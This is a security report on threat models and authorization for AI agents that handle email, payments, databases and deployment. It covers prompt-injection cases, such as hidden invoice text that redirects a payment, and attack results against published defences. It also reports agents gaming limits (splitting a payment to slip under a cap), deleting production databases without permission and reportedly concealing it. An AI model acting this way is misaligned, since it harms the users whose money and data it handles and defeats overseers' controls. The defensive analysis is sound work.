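# Threat models for AI agents that control email, payments, databases, code deployment and physical machines

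## What an acting AI agent is and what a threat model states

An AI agent is a system in which an AI model chooses actions and software carries them out, step after step. The model is usually a large language model, a program that has learned from huge amounts of text to continue the text it receives. The actions range from a web search to a bank transfer, and companies now connect agents to email accounts, payment services, databases, the systems that release new software, and physical machines. A threat model for an agent is a written account of what can go wrong when it acts, who or what might trigger the harm, and what each defence must do to stop it. Software engineers have written threat models for decades, but mostly for programs whose steps a programmer had fixed in advance.

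Definitions of "agent" vary. *Emerging Security Practices for AI Agents*, a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an AI industry body, broadly defines an agent as a system that uses outside tools to pursue a goal for a user. *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, which the Australian Signals Directorate wrote with American, Canadian, New Zealand and British agencies, puts more weight on agents' autonomy in pursuing loosely specified goals without continuous human intervention. The broad definition is enough for a threat model, because harm becomes possible as soon as a model's output changes something outside the model.

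### The agent loop

For example, a small company might use an assistant built on a language model to pay the invoices that suppliers email to a shared mailbox. The assistant's programmer has given the model three tools, which are named functions with a description of the arguments each one takes. One reads email, one looks up a supplier in the company's database, and one makes payments. A manager types the goal, "Pay the invoices that came in today."

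1. The software sends the model the goal, some standing instructions and the list of tools.
2. The model outputs a tool call, a structured request to run a named function with given arguments. Here it is a request to read the newest email.
3. The software runs the function and adds the result to the text the model has received so far. The email holds an invoice from Harrow Print for €1,840.
4. The model runs again on the longer text and outputs a call to look up Harrow Print. The database returns an account number and an open order for €1,840.
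5. The model outputs a call to the payment function with that account and amount. The software sends the request to the bank and adds the bank's confirmation to the text.
6. The model outputs an ordinary message, "I paid one invoice", and the loop ends.

Bolin (2026), in *Unrolling the Codex agent loop*, describes the same cycle inside Codex, OpenAI's programming agent, and notes that an agent could make hundreds of tool calls before it returns control to the user. Anthropic's *How tool use works*, written for developers who build on the company's Claude models, says that the model "never runs anything on its own". Ordinary software carries out the model's requests and can hold a request back.

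### Whose authority an action uses

The bank receives the payment request through its API (application programming interface), the set of requests that a service accepts from other programs. It accepts the request because it comes with a credential, such as a key, token or password. Many credentials work for whoever holds them. Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) point out in *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* that a service receiving a fixed API key cannot distinguish the intended agent from a hijacked one.

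In security engineering, a principal is the person, organisation or program whose authority an action uses. The glossary of *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (1975) also calls the principal "the unit of accountability". The invoice payment involves several principals: the manager who asked, the company that owns the account and set up the assistant, the assistant itself, and the bank's service. Authority passes between them by delegation, and in a sound design it narrows at each step. But the manager delegated in plain English. "Pay the invoices that came in today" contains no list of accounts or amounts that a computer could check, and standard access tokens do little to supply those limits. Surapani and colleagues give the example of a token with the permission "email.send", which specifies neither the recipient nor the task.

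What an agent may do (its authority) differs from what its credentials and skills make possible (its technical ability). The payment key in the example might work for any account in the world, up to the company's whole balance, but the manager's authority covers only a few genuine invoices. The Australian Signals Directorate describes an agent with write access to a company's whole file system, which it needs to install security patches. A malicious insider outside the privileged IT group asks it to apply a patch and also clean up the firewall logs. The agent deletes the logs because its permissions allow it. Engineers call this pattern a confused deputy: someone who lacks the authority to do something gets a program with legitimate authority to do it for them.

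### The parts of a threat model

The Threat Modeling Manifesto's *What is threat modeling?* sets out four questions about the system under study, the ways it could fail, the response to each failure, and whether the analysis was good enough. A written threat model usually answers them under a few headings. Assets are the things worth protecting. Sources of harm are the people, programs and errors that could damage them, and entry points are where outside input gets in. A trust boundary separates parts of the system that are under different authorities, so anything that crosses it needs checking. OWASP's *Threat Modeling Project*, from a non-profit that works on software security, also asks for assumptions that people can check or challenge later. The last heading covers what is out of scope. W3C's *Threat Modeling Guide* (2026), a draft from the body that sets web standards, says even out-of-scope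 threats should be recorded, because someone else may be able to deal with them.

Threat models for agents list more assets than one might expect. *Agentao* (2026), which describes software for running agents, includes the agent's stored memory and the integrity of the results its tools return. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* (2026) also counts the capacity of human reviewers as an asset, because an attacker can exhaust them with plausible requests for confirmation.

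Sources differ on how to describe attackers. W3C leaves them out of its diagrams because, it argues, a wrong guess about their limits leaves a system open to unforeseen attacks. Papers on agents usually state a limit. Mellafe Zuvic (2026), in *Capability Gates Are Not Authorization*, considers agents that hold assets such as a payment key or a mailbox, and assumes an adversary who "controls content, not code". This adversary can write an email or a web page that the agent will read, but cannot alter the tools or the rules. That seems a reasonable compromise, because it specifies what the attacker can reach without assuming who they are or what they will try.

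Suppose the company adds an authorization layer to the invoice assistant. This is software outside the AI model that applies a written policy to allow a tool call, refuse it or pass it to a person before the call runs. A half-page threat model could then look like this.

| Part | Invoice assistant |
|---|---|
| System | A language model with three tools: read the mailbox, look up a supplier, pay. A check holds each payment request and compares it with a list of approved accounts and a limit of €5,000. |
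| Assets | The money in the account; the supplier records; the contents of the mailbox; the payment key; the log of what the assistant did. |
| Sources of harm | Anyone who can send an email to the mailbox; an employee who asks for payments outside their role; an AI model that misreads an invoice; a programmer who sets the limits too wide. |
| Entry points | Emails and attachments; supplier records; the manager's request; whatever text the tools return. |
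| Trust boundaries | Between outside senders and the mailbox; between the AI model and the software that runs its tools; between the company and the bank. |
| Assumptions | Every payment request passes the check. Finance staff write the list of approved accounts, and the assistant cannot change it. Only the payment function can read the payment key. Nobody has tampered with the check. |
| Out of scope | A break-in at the bank; a dishonest member of the finance staff; theft of the company's server. |
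| Promise | The assistant sends no money to an account off the list, and no single payment above €5,000. |

The promise is narrow, so the assistant could still pay Harrow Print twice or send €4,900 to an approved supplier to whom the company owes nothing.

### What the assumptions decide

The internet's own threat model shows how assumptions limit the protection a protocol can offer. *Guidelines for Writing RFC Text on Security Considerations* (Rescorla and Korver, 2003) sets out the standard advice for people who design internet protocols. Its central passage, quoted in *Internet Threat Model Evolution* (Arkko, 2020), says designers should assume that the attacker controls nearly all of the channel between two computers and that neither computer has been compromised. A protocol designed under these assumptions can keep data secret in transit, but it offers very little protection to someone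 whose laptop already runs the attacker's software.

The promise about the invoice assistant depends mainly on the assumption that "every payment request passes the check". Suppose a programmer later adds a fourth tool that runs any command on the company's server, and the payment key sits in a file on that server. The assistant can now bypass the check and contact the bank directly, so the promise no longer holds, even though the check still works on every request it receives. *Agent libOS* (2026), a design for controlling what agents can reach, makes the general point that a refusal is evidence that one particular action did not go through, but not that every other route to the same effect is closed.

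Gaps like this occur in ordinary products. The sandbox in Codex, an isolated environment that limits which files and networks a program can reach, covers only the product's own command-line tool. Bolin writes that tools from other providers must enforce their own limits. Some of Anthropic's tools, including web search and code execution, run on Anthropic's servers, and a call to them normally appears in the customer's software only after it has run. A check inside that software could catch every payment and still miss those calls. This matters more for secrets than for money, because an agent can leak data by requesting a web address that contains it.

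The assumption about the approved list is just as easy to break. If the assistant also updates the supplier records from incoming mail, and the check takes its approved accounts from those records, a false "we have changed banks" email puts the attacker's account on the list, and the next payment passes the check. Mellafe Zuvic therefore requires that no part of the policy come from the output of a language model at any stage, including when people first write it. On a literal reading, a company would break this rule if its staff let an AI model draft the configuration file, even if a person reviewed the draft.

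The trusted computing base is the set of components that must work correctly for a guarantee to hold. A threat model gains nothing by leaving some of them off its list. *AGATE* (2026), which describes a defence at the level of tool calls, includes the mechanism that intercepts calls and the one that delivers a person's approval. It warns that the defence still depends on the surrounding software even if the list omits it.

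### Threats and hazards

OWASP uses "threat" for both malicious events and accidents such as a failed disk. Separating the two is useful for agents, so "threat" here means harm that an adversary tries to cause, and "hazard" means a condition that can lead to harm without an adversary. A forged Harrow Print invoice with a new account number is a threat. Misreading "1.840,00" as 184,000 is a hazard, as is paying again because the bank's confirmation arrived late. *Intent-Governed Tool Authorization for AI Agents* puts wrong tool choices, unsafe retries and careless configuration in the same list as attackers.

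One list makes sense for both causes because either can produce the same bad payment, and a check on the payment works the same way in both cases. Mellafe Zuvic similarly argues that the check refuses a forbidden call whether the attack came through a malicious email or a backdoor in the model.

The evidence a company needs is different, though. It can estimate how often its assistant misreads an amount by counting past mistakes, but such a count is a poor guide to attacks, because an adversary looks for the input that works. Mellafe Zuvic reports a test in which planted text requested a forbidden action, either crudely or as a step that the user's task supposedly required. The model glm-4.7 attempted the action in 28% of trials with the crude version and in all trials with the task-like version. For mistral-large, the rate rose from 3% to 46%. A third model, Latam-GPT, went from 24% down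 to 4% in Spanish, perhaps because of how the test handled its output. The tests ran in a sealed environment and no money moved, but a team that had tried only the crude wording would have rated mistral-large nearly safe.

### Why older threat models fit badly

A conventional payment program treats the text of an email as data. It copies an amount from the text but never follows instructions in it. When attackers have found ways to get data run as commands, engineers have often been able to restore the separation between the two. The best-known case is SQL injection, in which someone types a database command into a field on a web page and the database runs it. Engineers prevent this by having the program send its own command separately from the typed text, so that the database cannot run the text as a command.

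Language models have no such separation. In *Prompt injection is not SQL injection (it may be worse)*, David C, a technical director at Britain's National Cyber Security Centre, explains that a model only ever predicts the next token, or fragment of text, from all the text so far. The model in the invoice assistant both reads email from strangers and chooses the payment, and it receives the manager's goal and the supplier's email as one stream of text. An attacker can therefore put text in the email that the agent treats as instructions, which is called prompt injection. David C doubts that anyone will fully eliminate it and calls the language model an "inherently confusable deputy".

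Threat modelling also relies heavily on diagrams, which W3C says are often its most critical element. W3C also holds that analysts can describe the system under attack completely, whatever the attacker intends. That is much harder with an agent. As *Agent-Sentry* (2026) observes, the model decides the order of steps while it runs, so nobody knows all the possible flows beforehand. An analyst can establish that an ordinary program has no path from the mailbox to the bank, but with an agent, the cautious assumption is that text from any tool can influence a call to any other. Three tools make 6 ordered pairs, and forty make 1,560.

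The mailbox is also awkward to place in such a diagram because, as Surapani and colleagues note, it is both something to protect and a source of hostile instructions. They propose using two diagrams to decide on each tool call, one showing who gave authority to whom and the other showing where each piece of content came from.

Sources differ in emphasis on how much existing security practice still applies to agents. The Frontier Model Forum writes that agents pose a new class of problems that existing security frameworks weren't built for, but in the same brief it considers conventional controls well suited to the tools and the environment they run in. The Australian Signals Directorate wants organisations to handle agents within their existing frameworks. These positions are compatible if the trust boundary moves. Older threat models assumed that the component choosing the action was trustworthy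 code, whereas Mellafe Zuvic puts the language model outside the boundary and treats its output as another input to check. The Australian Signals Directorate still advises using agents only for low-risk, non-sensitive tasks, which on a plain reading rules out an assistant that pays invoices.

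## The kinds of harm and where they start

The division into threats and hazards is too coarse for choosing defences. It groups a stranger's email with an employee's improper request, and a misread amount with a faulty add-on. Classifying cases by where the harm started and what it damaged gives finer categories.

### Six sources

Harm from the invoice assistant could start in at least six ways.

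| Source | Example |
|---|---|
| An outside attacker | A stranger sends an invoice with hidden text that tells the assistant to pay a different account. |
| A legitimate user who exceeds their rights | An employee who may look up invoices, but not approve them, asks the assistant to pay a friend's firm. |
| An honest mistake by the agent | The model reads "1.840,00" as 184,000. |
| An aim nobody set | The €5,000 limit blocks an €8,000 payment, so the assistant sends two payments of €4,000. |
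| A faulty or malicious component | After an update, the tool that reads the mailbox also copies every email to a stranger's server. |
| Interaction between systems | A supplier's own agent resends any invoice that nobody has confirmed within a minute, and the assistant pays every copy. |

Several of these have real counterparts. Atherton (2026), in *AI Incident Roundup*, a periodic review of new entries in the public AI Incident Database, lists malicious add-ons for the agent OpenClaw that reportedly stole credentials. The same review describes an apparent accident in which Google's coding tool Antigravity reportedly deleted a user's whole D: drive while trying to clear one project's cache. The August edition describes an outsider who reportedly used a prompt in Morse code to make a trading bot transfer $200,000 in tokens.

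The hardest line to draw is between an honest mistake and an aim nobody set. An agent needs no agenda of its own to cross it. According to Scientific American, a broad goal and real-world access are enough, because the agent can exploit ambiguities in the rules. The Australian Signals Directorate gives the example of an agent told to maximise a system's uptime, which turns off security updates because they force reboots. Researchers call this specification gaming, where the agent meets the goal as written but defeats its purpose. A rough test is whether correcting the agent's facts would change what it does. Correcting the figure would lead the assistant that misread €1,840 to pay the right sum, but the assistant that split the €8,000 payment had no facts to correct.

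METR evaluates AI models for dangerous abilities. Its *Documented AI Agent Incidents* lists 44 cases in which agents clearly acted against the user's intention, and grades each for overreach and deception. Twenty-five involved both. In five, the agent's actions could have fooled the user even on closer review. No agent in the catalogue effectively disabled monitoring or erased its logs.

Outsiders can seldom apply the test to a real incident. In July 2025, Replit's coding agent deleted a customer's live production database during a freeze on changes. *When AI Agents Act on Our Behalf* (Wang, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) quotes the agent's admission that it did so without permission. *Agentic Security* (Sotiropoulos, 2026) attributes the deletion to a maintenance task that the agent had made up, and cites Replit's chief executive as saying that the agent then hid what it had done. Both accounts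 could be true of different moments, but they suggest different defences. *Incident Analysis for AI Agents* (Ezell, Roberts-Gaal and Chan, 2025) points out that public data leaves out useful evidence such as an agent's chain of thought, the text a model writes before it acts.

### Five effects

Computer security traditionally distinguishes damage to the confidentiality, integrity and availability of information. The corresponding harms are disclosure, where someone sees data they should not see; corruption, where data becomes wrong or disappears; and loss of service, where a system stops working when people need it. For agents, loss of money and bodily injury are worth adding to the list. A runaway agent can run up a ruinous bill without disclosing or corrupting any data or interrupting any service. *Agent-Inflicted Damage* (Halamish and Tokarev, 2026) describes an agent stuck in a loop that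 made 2.3 million API calls over a weekend. As for injury, Atherton's August list includes a robotaxi that struck two pedestrians in Zhuzhou, China.

One incident often has several effects. In April 2026 a coding agent took nine seconds to delete the production database and backups of PocketOS, which makes software for car rental firms. Halamish and Tokarev report that bookings disappeared and the rental firms could not operate normally. Recovery took more than two days, and some recent data was never recovered. The incident involved corruption, loss of service and presumably loss of money, so incident records should allow more than one effect.

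The source of a harm matters most for judging how likely it is, while the effect matters most for judging how bad it would be and whether anyone could undo it. For example, a bank can sometimes recover a payment, but nobody can undo the leak of a customer list once strangers have read it.

### Three published schemes

Official and community bodies have sorted the same material differently. OWASP (2025) released a list of ten categories in December 2025, with input from more than 100 contributors, including researchers and companies. The category names below come from the launch post, *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, by Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario, and the explanations summarize Sotiropoulos's slides.

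| Category | What goes wrong |
|---|---|
| ASI01 Agent Goal Hijack | Text planted in something the agent reads replaces the user's goal with an attacker's. |
| ASI02 Tool Misuse and Exploitation | The agent uses a legitimate tool harmfully, for example by deleting valid records as "old". |
| ASI03 Identity and Privilege Abuse | The agent acts with credentials or rights that it should not have inherited. |
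| ASI04 Agentic Supply Chain Vulnerabilities | An outside tool, model or prompt that the agent loads changes its behaviour for the worse. |
| ASI05 Unexpected Code Execution | The agent writes or runs unsafe code in the course of a task. |
| ASI06 Memory and Context Poisoning | False information in the agent's memory distorts later tasks. |
| ASI07 Insecure Inter-Agent Communication | Someone forges, alters or replays messages between agents. |
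| ASI08 Cascading Failures | One fault or false signal spreads through linked agents. |
| ASI09 Human-Agent Trust Exploitation | A confident but misleading explanation gets a person to approve something harmful. |
| ASI10 Rogue Agents | A compromised or misaligned agent departs from its purpose and acts independently. |

In their May 2026 guidance, the Australian Signals Directorate and its five partner agencies sort the risks into five classes. *Privilege* risks come from giving an agent more access than it needs. In the agencies' scenario, an organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only at launch. Other agents come to rely on its output. An attacker then compromises a low-risk tool in the procurement agent's workflow and inherits the agent's access, which is enough to change contracts and approve payments.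 No alert goes off, and the logs look legitimate because the actions appear under a trusted agent's name.

*Design and configuration* risks come from the way people set a system up. In the example scenario, a customer support agent relies on permission decisions stored at start-up. An attacker who later takes over a scheduling add-on can use sensitive account functions without a fresh check, and then reach the neighbouring agents that handle billing and refunds. *Behaviour* risks come from unexpected or exploitable actions by the agent. The agencies include the patching agent that deletes firewall logs for an insider in this category.

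*Structural* risks arise from the connections between agents. For example, a small coordination fault can make agents pass unclear tasks back and forth until they strain the system, and some may start to accept others' invented outputs as true. *Accountability* risks appear after something has gone wrong. If several agents together approve a wrong payment, scattered logs can make it hard to trace the error to an agent or design choice.

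NIST's *Request for Information Regarding Security Considerations for Artificial Intelligence Agents* (2026), a call for evidence from the US standards institute, has only three classes:

- adversarial attacks, either through the data that a model learns from or through what it reads while working;
- backdoors, which someone has deliberately planted in a model;
- uncompromised models whose behaviour still threatens confidentiality, availability or integrity, for example through specification gaming.

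NIST sets aside the use of agents to carry out cyberattacks and flaws that agents share with other software, such as weak login checks. *Summary Analysis of Responses to the Request for Information* (Riggs, Hamin and colleagues, 2026) reports that respondents widely agreed that agents bring new threats and that existing security practice needs adapting. NIST had addressed its request mainly to developers, deployers and security researchers, so this agreement is not very surprising.

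### Causes and effects on the same list

Classifying a few cases under all three schemes shows where the schemes overlap and leave gaps. These classifications are interpretations of the published definitions, and some are debatable.

| Case | OWASP's ten | The agencies' five | NIST's three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hidden text in an email redirects a payment | ASI01 | Behaviour | Adversarial attack |
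| An insider gets an agent to delete firewall logs | ASI03 | Behaviour, though excess privilege made it possible | Adversarial attack, if an employee's request counts as one |
| The agent misreads an amount | No clear place | Accountability, which includes accuracy | Uncompromised model |
| An agent turns off security updates to avoid reboots | ASI10 | Behaviour | Uncompromised model |
| An add-on steals credentials | ASI04 | Structural, or design if nobody vetted it | Mostly outside the scope |
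| A false alarm spreads through several agents | ASI08 | Structural | Uncompromised model, if no attacker raised the alarm |

The schemes are fairly consistent on planted instructions and specification gaming. They differ most on ordinary error, even though a misread amount is among the first things an accountant would worry about.

Much of the overlap comes from mixing causes with effects. On OWASP's list, poisoned memory is a cause, unexpected code execution is an effect, perhaps of a hijacked goal or a bad component, and "cascading failure" describes how far an earlier fault spread. An attack that poisons an agent's memory, makes it run a malicious script and brings down three other agents belongs under all three headings. The agencies' classes also mix causes, such as excess privilege, with effects, such as an untraceable payment error. The agencies describe the procurement agent as a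 confused deputy, and the patching agent is one too, but the two scenarios are in different classes.

None of the three schemes has a separate category for loss of money or bodily injury, though NIST asks how agents interact with machinery, and its notice mentions catastrophic harm to public safety. OWASP's list covers software agents, so a team that runs warehouse robots would also need another list.

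*The Helpful Agent Problem Part I*, from the security company Cyera, makes a different complaint, that OWASP treats failures without an adversary as edge cases in a threat model built around attackers. Cyera sells a product for this problem, but the criticism is mostly fair. Most of Sotiropoulos's short definitions mention attackers, poisoned input or tampering, and the one for cascading failures is unusual in explicitly allowing for a simple fault. NIST's class for uncompromised models and the agencies' behaviour class cover unintended harm better.

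For planning, the lists are more useful for finding routes to harm than for classifying them. A team can go through OWASP's ten categories to find routes it had missed, then record each one by its source and effects.

### Incident counts in 2026

Published totals range from 44 to about 18,100, mainly because the compilers count different things. The highest comes from the OECD, an organisation of mostly wealthy countries, whose monitor collects incidents and hazards involving any kind of AI from news articles. A hazard can be only a possibility. For example, *Rubrik Research Warns of Security Gaps* (OECD, 2026) covers a security vendor's warning that companies were adopting agents too fast, not a specific action by an agent.

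Wang and colleagues started from 3,754 records in two public repositories, the AI Incident Database and a similar one called AIAAIC. They searched by product name, tag and title, removed duplicates, and were left with 950 candidates. After reading the sources for each, they kept 695. They also checked a random 280 of the 2,775 records their searches had excluded and found 23 that belonged in the set. At that rate, the searches missed about 230 relevant records. The two repositories also overlap little. Of 30 incidents with "agent" in the title, only six appeared in both. The definition used to select incidents is also broad enough to include the Bing chatbot that declared its love to a journalist in 2023.

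*The Agent Incident Registry* (Kumar, HN and colleagues, 2026) is probably the most careful count of incidents, because it separates harm that happened from harm that someone showed to be possible. It merges 602 candidates into 487 records, each with a source and a supporting quotation. Only 184 of those records involved real harm to a real party.

| How the event became known | Records | With real harm |
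|---|---|---|
| Attack or attempted attack in actual use | 110 | 92 |
| Failure with no adversary | 92 | 87 |
| Vulnerability reported by its finder | 199 | 2 |
| Research demonstration | 86 | 3 |

Nearly half of the harmful records (87 of 184) had no adversary. Halamish and Tokarev, who work for Cyera, similarly found no outside attacker in 188 of 344 verified cases. The two counts draw on some of the same kinds of public sources, so they are not independent evidence. Still, they make it hard to defend a threat model that considers only attackers. Tests of agents often consider only attackers. For example, Kumar and colleagues found that an attacker triggers every one of the 1,054 test cases in InjecAgent.

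### Who does the counting

Cyera's figures need more caution than its headline suggests. Halamish and Tokarev began with 7,246 public records, used Anthropic's Claude to filter and group them, then reviewed the results by hand. Their categories add up to 218 incidents, which matches neither the 344 nor the 188. They also list three separate incidents, each with a bill of exactly $47,000, which could well be one story counted three times. Cyera's *The Helpful Agent Problem Part III* (2026) is part of a series of posts promoting the launch of a product called Agent Guardian.

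Another vendor, StackGen, analysed almost 180,000 public records and found at least nine documented cases since the previous year in which agents wiped data or destroyed live systems, according to the trade news site Channel Dive. Halamish and Tokarev count 65 cases of deletion and code destruction. Their period starts earlier, in September 2023, but they found only 27 cases of any kind between January and November 2025, so the dates alone are unlikely to explain the gap. The two firms probably disagree about what counts as documented. Several of Cyera's examples are complaints that single users posted on a public page for reporting software faults.

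Commercial interests also affect the more neutral sources. Enkrypt AI's *Agent Incident Registry*, which publishes the data of Kumar and colleagues, sorts records by the company's own risk taxonomy. Security vendors helped shape OWASP's list, and one of them, Human, used its published endorsement to promote a product for governing agents. These interests don't make the incidents false, but they give companies that sell protection a reason to count incidents generously. Companies whose agents have deleted something have a reason to keep quiet, and nobody knows which bias is larger.

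Differences in how much companies disclose also skew the count. Of METR's 44 incidents, 21 come from Anthropic's published reports on its own models and 3 from an OpenAI post. This gap reflects what the two companies publish more than whose agents behave worse. Another 18 come from METR's own tests, where staff picked the most interesting from a much larger number of cheating attempts. METR says it cannot rule out much more severe incidents that companies did not report or did not notice.

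### Why the counts give no rates

These totals can't be converted into rates without knowing how many tasks agents carried out. Suppose Cyera's count of 65 deletions were complete and correct. The rate would be one deletion in about 150,000 tasks if agents had done ten million comparable tasks in the period, but one in about 150 million if they had done ten billion. A company deciding whether to connect an agent to its database would want to know the actual rate, and no public source provides it.

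Trends have the same weakness. Halamish and Tokarev found a sharp rise in incidents from December 2025, which they link to the spread of coding agents, but more use would produce more incidents even if each task had become safer. In Atherton's two reviews, the share of agent and cybersecurity cases fell from 12 of 109 new entries to 11 of 148. Atherton warns against reading the groups as frequencies, because they partly reflect what the editors chose to research. One batch has many cases from Kosovo because Atherton went looking for them, and several agent incidents from late July missed the cut-off.

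Comparisons between kinds of agent are just as misleading. Among records where a generative AI system acted, Kumar and colleagues found real harm in 8% of those about agents that need a person's approval and 54% of those about fully autonomous agents. This gap may reflect the kinds of record in each group rather than the effect of approval. The approval group contains only one attack in actual use and one failure without an adversary. Nearly all its other records are researchers' findings, which seldom involve harm whatever the type of agent. Kumar and colleagues therefore draw no conclusion about autonomy.

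They also leave the performance of safeguards out of their statistics, because too few sources recorded it adequately. A payment that an authorization layer refuses rarely appears in a news story or a database, so public records can't show how much harm such checks already prevent. Measuring that would require complete logs of allowed and refused calls, which the companies that run the agents hold.

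## What an authorization layer checks

The invoice assistant's authorization layer checks each payment against the company's policy before the request reaches the bank. Companies also use several other controls on agents, which are easy to confuse with authorization because each can stop some bad payments.

### Authorization and other controls

Authentication establishes who is making a request, and authorization establishes whether they may take the specific action requested. As Surapani and colleagues point out, an agent with a valid token can be authenticated but not authorized. Authorization also differs from sandboxing, which restricts what a program can reach; from model-based screening, in which a second AI model judges whether a request looks harmful; and from training, which changes the agent's own model so that it requests fewer harmful actions.

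Suppose a forged Harrow Print invoice leads the assistant to request a payment to a stranger's account.

| Control | What happens to the payment |
|---|---|
| Authentication | The bank recognises the company's payment key and accepts the request. |
| Sandbox | The request goes to the bank's usual address, which the sandbox has to allow, so the payment runs. |
| Screening | The second model may or may not find the request suspicious. |
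| Training | The assistant's model may or may not request the payment in the first place. |
| Authorization | The account is not on the approved list, so the payment does not run. |

Training and screening can catch problems that no policy mentions, such as an approved supplier's invoice that reads oddly. But they work only some of the time, and an attacker can try again. If each attempt has a 1% chance of success, 100 independent attempts have about a 63% chance of at least one success. *Policy Compiler for Secure Agentic Systems* (Palumbo, Choudhary and colleagues, 2026) cites a test in which Milad Nasr and colleagues got past all 12 of the published defences they attacked, with success rates above 90% against most of them. Surapani and colleagues still value training as a first filter because it reduces the number of bad requests that reach the authorization layer.

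These controls overlap. *Before the Tool Call* (Uchibeke, 2026) describes ceLLMate, a sandbox for agents that use a web browser. ceLLMate translates web requests into meaningful actions and blocks any that its policy does not allow, which is very close to authorization. Whatever a control is called, what it can enforce depends on the information available when it allows or blocks an action.

### Ideas from the 1970s

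In 1971 the computer scientist Butler Lampson described permissions as a table, now known as the access matrix. Each row is a subject (a person or program), each column is an object, and each cell lists what the subject may do to the object. A matrix for the invoice company might look like this.

| | Mailbox | Supplier records | Payment function |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manager | read, send | read, change | pay |
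| Assistant | read | read | pay |
| Supplier | send to | nothing | nothing |

A system can store the access matrix by column, as a list of who may use each object, or by row, as a list of what each subject may do. Either way, the entry "pay" is too coarse for an agent because it contains no amount or recipient. Permissions based on job roles have the same weakness. Rules can instead use attributes such as the recipient, the time and the purpose of the task, but Surapani and colleagues warn that attributes are only as reliable as their source. If the agent's model supplies the "purpose", the authorization decision depends on the component it is supposed to control.

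In a 1972 report for the US Air Force, James Anderson described the reference monitor, a component that checks every attempt to use a protected object against the policy. He required that the monitor be tamper-proof, that every access go through it, and that it be small enough to test thoroughly. *Securing AI agents*, a blog post that applies the idea to language models, adds that rephrasing a request should never change the decision.

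Jerome Saltzer and Michael Schroeder turned this line of work into a set of design principles in *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems*. Three of them matter most here:

- **Least privilege:** a program should have only the permissions that its job needs.
- **Complete mediation:** the system should check every access, including repeated ones.
- **Fail-safe defaults:** access should require an explicit grant, so that a forgotten entry leads to a refusal.

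Least privilege is hard to apply to agents because much of their value comes from choosing their own steps, which tempts developers to give them every tool at the start. Surapani and colleagues want designers to apply the principle to which tools the model can see, whether the current step needs a tool, which arguments the model can pass, how much data comes back, and which rights an agent can pass on to other agents. Complete mediation requires the software to check every call, which rules out the common shortcut of relying on a user's one-time approval of a tool or account.

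### The Open Agent Passport

The Open Agent Passport is an open specification that Uchibeke published in March 2026. It closely follows the reference monitor. An agent's passport is a signed record of its identity, its capabilities (the kinds of action it may take) and its limits. A policy pack is a set of rules for one kind of action, and Uchibeke's library has 21 packs, covering actions from card charges to contract review. Before each tool call, the software that runs the agent pauses and calls a function:

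authorize(T, P, Π) → (D, L)

T is the tool call with its arguments and context, P is the passport, and Π is the policy pack. D is the decision, which is allow, deny or escalate, and L is a signed log entry. The function applies its tests in a fixed order:

1. It denies the call if the passport is not active, for example because someone has suspended it.
2. It denies the call if the passport does not list the capability, such as "payments.charge".
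3. It looks up the policy pack for that capability and denies the call if there is none.
4. It denies the call if the passport's assurance level is too low. This level reflects how thoroughly someone has verified the identity behind the agent, from a bare self-declaration up to government identification and bank statements.
5. It goes through the pack's rules one at a time and denies the call at the first violation.
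6. If the passport requires approval, it returns "escalate", which hands the decision to a person. Uchibeke had specified this outcome but not yet built it.
7. Otherwise it allows the call.

The rules contain only comparisons and membership tests, such as "the amount exceeds the limit" or "the currency is not on the list". They have no loops and don't call an AI model, so the function always finishes and the same inputs always produce the same decision. In Uchibeke's measurements, the online version took a median of 53 milliseconds, excluding network latency.

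The authorization layer refuses a call by default when the passport is invalid, when no policy pack exists, or when the agent's software cannot reach the authorization service. Operators can choose to allow calls in the last case while they develop or migrate a system, and the log then records the override. Within a policy pack, a call is allowed unless it breaks a rule. The sample pack for refunds has rules on the amount, the currency and the reason code, but none on who receives the money. If a pack's author forgets a whole capability, calls to it are refused, as Saltzer and Schroeder would want, but if the author forgets a single rule, the calls it should have blocked can go through.

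### A $500 charge against a $100 limit

To compare the passport with a sandbox, Uchibeke describes an agent that may charge up to $100 per transaction and requests a charge of $500. The passport is active and lists "payments.charge", a policy pack exists, and the assurance level is high enough, so the call passes the first four tests. The fifth test compares the $500 request with the $100 limit and denies the call with the code "oap.limit_exceeded", so no money moves. The agent receives the reason, which it can explain to the user, and a signed entry is added to the log.

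In this thought experiment, a sandbox would let the same charge through. It has to allow network traffic to the payment provider for the agent to do its job, and an ordinary sandbox does not check whether $500 is too much. An operator could place a gateway at the edge of the sandbox to check the amounts, but that gateway would be an authorization layer.

The sandbox does better when a permitted action starts a process that the authorization layer cannot see. Suppose a coding agent is allowed to run a project's tests, and someone has hidden hostile code in one of them. The authorization layer would allow the tests to run. Uchibeke cites Nvidia security guidance warning that an application loses visibility once control passes to another process. A sandbox could still stop the hostile code from reading private files or contacting an unknown server. The two examples support Uchibeke's recommendation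 to use both controls for agents that handle money, data or code.

### Trust assumptions and exclusions

The passport's guarantee holds only if the agent's software calls the function before every tool call, the policy engine runs as specified, and the signing keys stay secret. Uchibeke accepts that nobody can prove the first condition from the algorithm, because it depends on the surrounding software. A tool that runs arbitrary commands on a server could violate that condition, as in the earlier example of the payment key in a file.

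Where authorization is enforced affects how safe that assumption is. Surapani and colleagues describe six possible enforcement points, from a guard beside the model to a check inside the service that receives the request. A check near the model has access to the task and the steps that led to the call, but other software can bypass it more easily. A check at the service is much harder to bypass, but often receives only a credential and a request. The passport runs in the agent's software, so it has the tool's name and arguments, but an attacker who controls that software can skip it. Surapani and colleagues recommend checks at several points for this reason.

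Uchibeke also lists what the passport does not defend against:

- actions within the agent's authority that have unintended side effects;
- attacks through content, since the function evaluates actions and not the text that led to them;
- a compromised version of the software that runs the agent;
- side channels, which leak information through indirect signals such as timing;
- attacks on the core of the operating system.

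The first exclusion is the broadest. It includes paying a genuine invoice twice and sending an honest but disastrous email to a permitted address. The function also checks each call separately, so a series of small transfers can add up to more than it would allow in a single transfer.

### The live contest

Uchibeke's company, APort Technologies, tested the passport in a public contest in which people tried to talk an AI banking agent into making unauthorized transfers. By March 2026 the contest had produced 4,437 authorization decisions, 2,419 of them refusals, across 1,151 sessions. On the easiest tier, with a permissive policy, 588 of 788 attempts (74.6%) succeeded. On the hardest tier, with a restrictive policy, none of 879 attempts succeeded, and nobody claimed the $5,000 prize. Uchibeke concludes that the policy, not the model, determined the outcome.

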